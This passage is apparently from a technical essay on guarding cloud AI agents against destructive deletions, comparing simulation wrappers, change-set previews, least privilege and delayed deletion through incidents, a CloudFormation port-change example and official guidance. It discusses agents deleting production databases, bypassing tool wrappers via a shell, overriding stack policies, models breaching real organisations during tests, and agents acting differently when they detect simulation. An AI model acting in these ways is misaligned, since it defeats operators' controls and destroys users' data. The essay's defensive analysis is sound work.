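Simulation and least privilege can each stop a deletion that the other would let through. The table shows how both, along with previews and delayed deletion, would have applied to the three incidents. This assumes that somebody had set up each control properly beforehand, even where the provider did not offer it at the time, and that the simulation ran in a wrapper around the agent's cloud tools but not its shell.

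| Incident | Simulation in a tool wrapper | Preview by the provider or its tools | Least privilege | Delayed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | Would not; the agent worked from a shell | Might stop; the list was correct, but someone had to read it | Would stop the data loss, if the role could not delete databases | Would stop the data loss but not the outage |
| PocketOS | Would not; the agent worked from a shell | Would not; the agent sent the deletion directly | Would stop, with a token limited to domains | Would stop the data loss but not the outage |
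| Cost Explorer | Might stop; the agent's route is unknown | Might stop; it is unknown whether anyone saw a preview | Might stop; Amazon blames a broad role, but the task may have required deletion | Might stop; restoring the environment may have been quicker than rebuilding it |

Only controls that the provider enforces are marked "would stop." The choice of cases partly explains this, since two of the three agents worked from a shell, where a tool wrapper is weakest. Incidents also become public when a control fails, while nobody has a reason to write about a bad request that a wrapper blocked. These three incidents therefore cannot show how often each control works.

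### A port change that deletes a database

The case for simulation is that a permitted action can still be harmful in context. Suppose an agent uses CloudFormation to maintain the online shop's infrastructure as a stack, a group of resources that share one template. The agent's task is to move the production database to a different network port. It changes one line of the template, replacing 5432 with 5433. In simplified form, the database's entry now looks like this:

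```
"OrdersProd": {
  "Type": "AWS::RDS::DBInstance",
  "DeletionPolicy": "Retain",
  "Properties": {
    "Engine": "postgres",
    "DBInstanceClass": "db.t3.medium",
    "AllocatedStorage": "100",
    "Port": "5433"
  }
}
```

Changing the port replaces the whole database, even though it looks like an edit to one setting. According to AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources*, CloudFormation creates a new database with the new port, redirects the stack's other resources to it, and then deletes the old one. The new database is empty unless the template specifies a snapshot to restore. AWS warns that customers who have not taken a snapshot lose their data, because CloudFormation also deletes the automated snapshots and keeps only manual ones. The shop's services would then connect successfully to a database with no orders in it.

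The line `"DeletionPolicy": "Retain"` does not protect the old database in a replacement, because it applies only when someone deletes the stack or removes the database from the template. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* describes the separate setting that controls what happens to the old database in a replacement.

An edit to a template can cause a resource to be replaced even if no setting's value changes. In *Can't push updates due to Cloudformation RDS template change*, a customer of the deployment tool Convox describes an update that explicitly set a database's encryption to "false", which was already the default when the old template left it unset. CloudFormation treated the edit as requiring a new database. The update was blocked only because the database had a custom name, and the error message gave instructions to rename the database and update the stack again. AWS warns that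 renaming such a resource also causes a replacement, so an agent that followed those instructions would have started the replacement that the error had prevented.

### Which permissions and stack policies apply

To make the port change, the agent needs permission to update the stack. AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation* explains that CloudFormation by default uses the caller's permissions on the database itself, so the agent's role must also allow creating and deleting databases. If the administrator has left out `rds:DeleteDBInstance`, AWS should refuse the final deletion, and the old data, including the orders, should survive. But by then CloudFormation has already redirected the shop to the empty database, so the missing permission would not prevent the outage.

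The caller can instead supply a service role, which CloudFormation uses on the caller's behalf. The deletion can then go through even if the agent's own role has no permission to delete databases. AWS warns administrators about callers who can pass CloudFormation a role more powerful than their own, and recommends a condition that restricts which roles they can pass.

Security engineers call this problem a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in four other countries use the term in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) for cases where a user with few rights gets a more privileged agent to do something the user could not do directly. In the port example, the agent is the one with few rights, and CloudFormation is the more privileged deputy.

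A stack policy can prevent the replacement altogether. According to AWS's *Prevent updates to stack resources*, a new stack has no such policy, so anyone who can update the stack can update everything in it. An administrator could add this one:

```
{
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "Update:*",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
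      "Action": ["Update:Replace", "Update:Delete"],
      "Principal": "*",
      "Resource": "LogicalResourceId/OrdersProd"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first statement is necessary because a stack policy denies any update it does not explicitly allow. The second overrides the first for `OrdersProd`, so the agent can change the database's settings in place but cannot replace or delete the database.

AWS describes stack policies as a fail-safe against accidents and tells customers to use IAM for access control. A stack policy applies only during stack updates, so it would not stop a direct request to delete the database. Anyone with the `SetStackPolicy` permission can also override the permanent policy by sending a temporary one with an update. An agent with this permission could treat a refused update as an error to fix and override the policy.

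### What the change set reports

If the agent creates a change set before updating the stack, the entry for the database should look roughly like this:

```
"ResourceChange": {
  "Action": "Modify",
  "LogicalResourceId": "OrdersProd",
  "ResourceType": "AWS::RDS::DBInstance",
  "Replacement": "True",
  "PolicyAction": "ReplaceAndDelete",
  "Details": [{
    "Target": {
      "Attribute": "Properties",
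      "Name": "Port",
      "RequiresRecreation": "Always"
    },
    "Evaluation": "Static",
    "ChangeSource": "DirectModification"
  }]
}
```

A CloudFormation change set lists a database replacement as `Modify`, even when CloudFormation will delete the original database. A policy rule that searches only for the action `Remove` would miss that deletion, so the rule also has to check `Replacement` and `PolicyAction`. A Terraform plan lists a replacement as both a deletion and a creation.

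The rule should also let a database change through automatically only when `Replacement` is `False`, because the value can be `Conditional` as well as `True`. `Static` means that CloudFormation knows the new port before it makes the change. If the port depended on something CloudFormation could work out only during the update, the evaluation would be `Dynamic`. AWS's *ResourceChange* explains that `Replacement` would then be `Conditional`, meaning that the database may or may not be replaced. AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks* recommends using the field to plan for replacements, so that customers do not lose data they have not backed up.

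The change set is enough to stop this update if a rule or a person checks it. It does not show whether anyone has made a manual snapshot, or that the shop would keep running with no orders. A rehearsal on a copy of the stack, with real data and working services, could reveal both.

A stack policy would take less effort than a simulation here and would be more certain to work, but someone has to write it, and that person must know that some edits replace a database. Simulation is most valuable for dangers nobody has thought to write a rule about, though an emulator can reveal only the dangers its developer knew about.

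### The argument for least privilege

The case for least privilege starts from where the check takes place:

1. The provider checks every request to its API, whichever program sent it.
2. An interceptor checks only the requests that pass through it.
3. An agent with a shell and a working credential can send requests that do not pass through the interceptor.
4. Therefore, simulation binds the agent only if the agent has no credential that works without the interceptor.
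5. Taking such a credential away from the agent is itself a form of least privilege.

If this is right, simulation cannot be enforced without some restriction on credentials, while a narrow role works with no simulator at all.

The provider's check is strong, but it covers only the provider's own API. A command sent inside a database, such as the `DROP SCHEMA` that a Railway customer reported, is subject to the database's permissions instead. The port example has another gap, which is that AWS may check the deletion against the service role rather than the agent's role.

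The second premise is true by definition, but the gaps it implies depend on where the interceptor sits. Whether the third is true depends on the agent. It was true at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, and it is true of most coding agents. It would be false for an assistant with five fixed tools, no shell and no way to run code. If a wrapper covered all five tools, the assistant couldn't bypass it, and simulation could constrain the assistant even without a separate credential.

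The fifth premise needs a qualification because something, usually a broker, must still hold a credential that can make the change. The agent then has few privileges, but the broker may have broad ones, and it will use them to carry out any request the simulator wrongly approves.

An administrator can apply this argument using CloudFormation's permissions. AWS lists `cloudformation:CreateChangeSet` and `cloudformation:UpdateStack` as separate actions, so the administrator could allow the agent only the first. A separate program would then read the change set, apply the rule about replacements and carry out the change under its own role. According to AWS's *Service roles for CloudFormation*, the administrator can also set up a service role that only CloudFormation can assume, so the agent cannot use it directly. If the agent had no permission to change databases any other way, it would have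 to go through the preview.

This argument is about which control an agent can avoid, and it doesn't prove that a narrow role prevents more harm than simulation does. An agent whose job includes updating the shop's stack could make the port change without avoiding either control.

### Whether useful agents need broad permissions

Engineers may object that an agent with a narrow role cannot do much. An agent that fixes a network problem in the morning and upgrades a database in the afternoon needs permissions for both, and whenever one is missing, the task fails and the agent has to ask for help.

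An agent does not need all of its permissions at the same time. In Noyan's tests, most of an agent's excess permissions were ones that its department used for other tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and removing extra rights as soon as the subtask is finished. Permissions also differ in how much damage they can do. An agent that diagnoses failures may have to read the settings of nearly every service, but it has little reason to delete any of them. Broad read access can still expose secrets, but the agent cannot use it to destroy a database unless one of those secrets is a more powerful credential.

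The objection is much stronger when the agent's job is to delete things. Suppose a company wants an agent to find and remove databases that nobody uses. The agent's role must allow it to delete databases, and an administrator can't limit the role to unused ones without first identifying them, which is the agent's job. Permissions can protect a few databases that the company knows it needs. For the rest, the company needs a simulation, a check of live traffic or a person to tell good deletions from bad ones.

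The Australian Signals Directorate takes the stricter view that organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks and never give them broad access. That would settle the objection, but many companies would have to give up the work that makes cloud agents attractive to them.

### Changes between the check and the execution

A simulation's verdict can go out of date before the action runs. If relevant changes arrive independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that at least one arrives during a delay of *t* hours is

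1 − *e*^(−λ*t*).

Suppose somebody makes a change that could alter the verdict every two hours on average, such as connecting a new service to a database. Then λ is 0.5 per hour, and the chance of an outdated verdict depends heavily on the type of check.

| Check | Delay before execution | Chance that the verdict is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Quick lookup or local mock | 1 second | 0.01% |
| Digital twin made of stubs | 8 seconds | 0.1% |
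| Rehearsal on a copy of the database | 30 minutes | 22% |
| Rehearsal, with approval from a person | 4 hours in total | 86% |

The rate is invented, and it could be much higher during an incident because several people may be making changes at once. The pattern does not depend on the exact rate, though. Copying the real database makes the simulator's model *M* more accurate, but it takes so long that the state *s* may be wrong by the time the result arrives.

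An operator can reduce the problem by freezing other changes during the rehearsal, or by repeating a quick lookup just before execution. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its recorded state has changed, but that record may not include a new application that has started using the database. AWS says CloudFormation's drift-aware change sets compare the template with both the last deployment and the resources' actual settings. This gives the check a more accurate starting point but doesn't account for changes people make afterwards.

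A permission check at the provider largely avoids this delay because it happens when the request arrives. Some agent systems lose that advantage because they decide only at start-up what an agent may do, then reuse the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow" decision, and recommends checking authorisation for each request.

### Harm spread over several steps

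A sequence of actions can be destructive even if each one would pass a check. Suppose the shop's rule is that an agent must ask a person before any action that would lose data that isn't backed up. One agent, told to reduce storage costs, deletes the manual snapshots of the production database. The rule allows this because the live database still contains everything. An hour later, a second agent tries to make the port change. If the simulator is using an inventory from that morning, it still counts the snapshots as available, so the rule allows the replacement too. CloudFormation then deletes the old database, which was the only remaining copy of the data.

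The simulator tested both actions against the morning's state, but the second action ran on the state left by the first. A simulator that tested the second action against the predicted result of the first would have caught it. It would still have allowed the first action, which left the shop one disk failure away from losing its orders. To block that action, the rule would have to require a minimum number of backups.

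Limits on the size of a change have a similar weakness. If a rule lets an agent remove up to 5 per cent of a cluster's machines at a time, ten requests in a row can reduce the cluster to 60 per cent of its original size. A limit on the total removed in a day would prevent this.

Simulating the agent's entire plan in advance would help with both cases, but an agent often chooses each step only after it has the result of the last one. As Qi and colleagues point out, a minor early error can cascade into actions with serious effects. The first step may also come from a different agent, as it did with the snapshots.

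Least privilege can break the sequence even if nobody recognises that the actions are connected. If the cost-cutting agent's role cannot delete snapshots of production databases, the second agent's mistake can be reversed. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dividing duties among agents in this way, with separate roles for coordinating work, reading data and making changes. An administrator could also ensure that no single role can delete both a database and its backups.

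### Rehearsals that reach real systems

A rehearsal is safe only if nothing in it can reach production. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. The models were attempting attacks because the evaluations tested hacking ability. An agent rehearsing a database change would not be attempting an attack, but if the rehearsal were misconfigured, its actions could also reach real machines.

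The separate credential that a rehearsal needs applies least privilege to the test environment instead of the agent's normal work. So does a network that blocks outgoing connections to unapproved destinations.

An agent that can tell a simulation from reality may behave differently in the two, so good behaviour in simulation does not prove that it will behave well in real execution.

### Fifty false alarms for each real one

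Even an accurate simulator produces mostly false alarms if destructive changes are rare. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, one of which is destructive, and the simulator detects 95 per cent of destructive changes but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. On average, it raises 0.95 true alarms and about 50 false ones (999 × 0.05).

The chance that a given alarm is real is

*P*(destructive | alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

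where *p* is the share of changes that are destructive, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. With these numbers it is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.04995), or about 1.9 per cent.

At five minutes per alarm, a person would spend more than four hours reviewing about 51 alarms to find one real problem. By then, the reviewer may be used to approving them. If the system blocked every flagged change instead, it would refuse about 50 good changes to stop one bad one. These figures are illustrative because Shadow Executor and GuardedAct report no detection or false-alarm rates for their simulators.

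| Changes simulated | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5% | 0.95 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1 |
| Only the 20 that delete or replace something | 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about half the alarms real, but it would require a far better simulator. In theory, simulating fewer changes has the same effect. If a simple rule picks out the 20 changes that delete or replace a resource, and the destructive one is among them, the reviewer gets about two alarms instead of 51. In practice, the false-alarm rate would probably be higher in this group, because harmless deletions resemble harmful ones more closely than ordinary edits do. But even at 50 per cent, there would be fewer than ten false alarms.

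This favours running lightweight checks first. A narrow role blocks what the agent never needs to do, a rule based on the preview selects the remaining deletions and replacements, and the simulator tests only those. The selection has to be reliable, because a rule that searched change sets only for `Remove` would miss the port change and never send it to the simulator.

Filtering does not help with missed detections. At a 95 per cent detection rate, the simulator misses one destructive change in 20, which with these numbers is one in every 20,000 changes overall. Backups and delayed deletion are still necessary for the changes it misses.

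### What official guidance recommends

Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). It gives far more weight to least privilege than to simulation, and calls strict adherence to least privilege "critical".

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is done, and having a central service decide whether to authorise each request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. These measures match the narrow roles and temporary credentials that AWS and OpenKedge use.

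The guidance recommends that developers train agents in simulated environments, where they can learn the consequences of actions without doing real damage, and test them in sandboxes before deployment. It does not advise operators to simulate each action before it runs. Its closest recommendation is to have a second agent check new tasks against policy before execution, but this check does not require predicting what the tasks would do to the infrastructure.

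For destructive actions, the agencies rely mainly on human approval. They recommend it where an error would have serious consequences, such as in system resets or the deletion of critical records. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also advise classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A simulator could help with that classification, since the port change looks reversible until someone works out what CloudFormation will do.

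The guidance covers agents of every kind, from email assistants to procurement systems, and most of these have no equivalent of a cloud emulator. That it does not mention simulating individual actions is therefore weak evidence against doing so. The agencies do not report tests of how well their recommended controls work, and they acknowledge that current evaluation methods only partly reflect real conditions. Until those methods improve, they advise organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. A shorter notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published on 24 July, refers readers to the joint guidance and mentions live monitoring, logging and a way to halt an agent.
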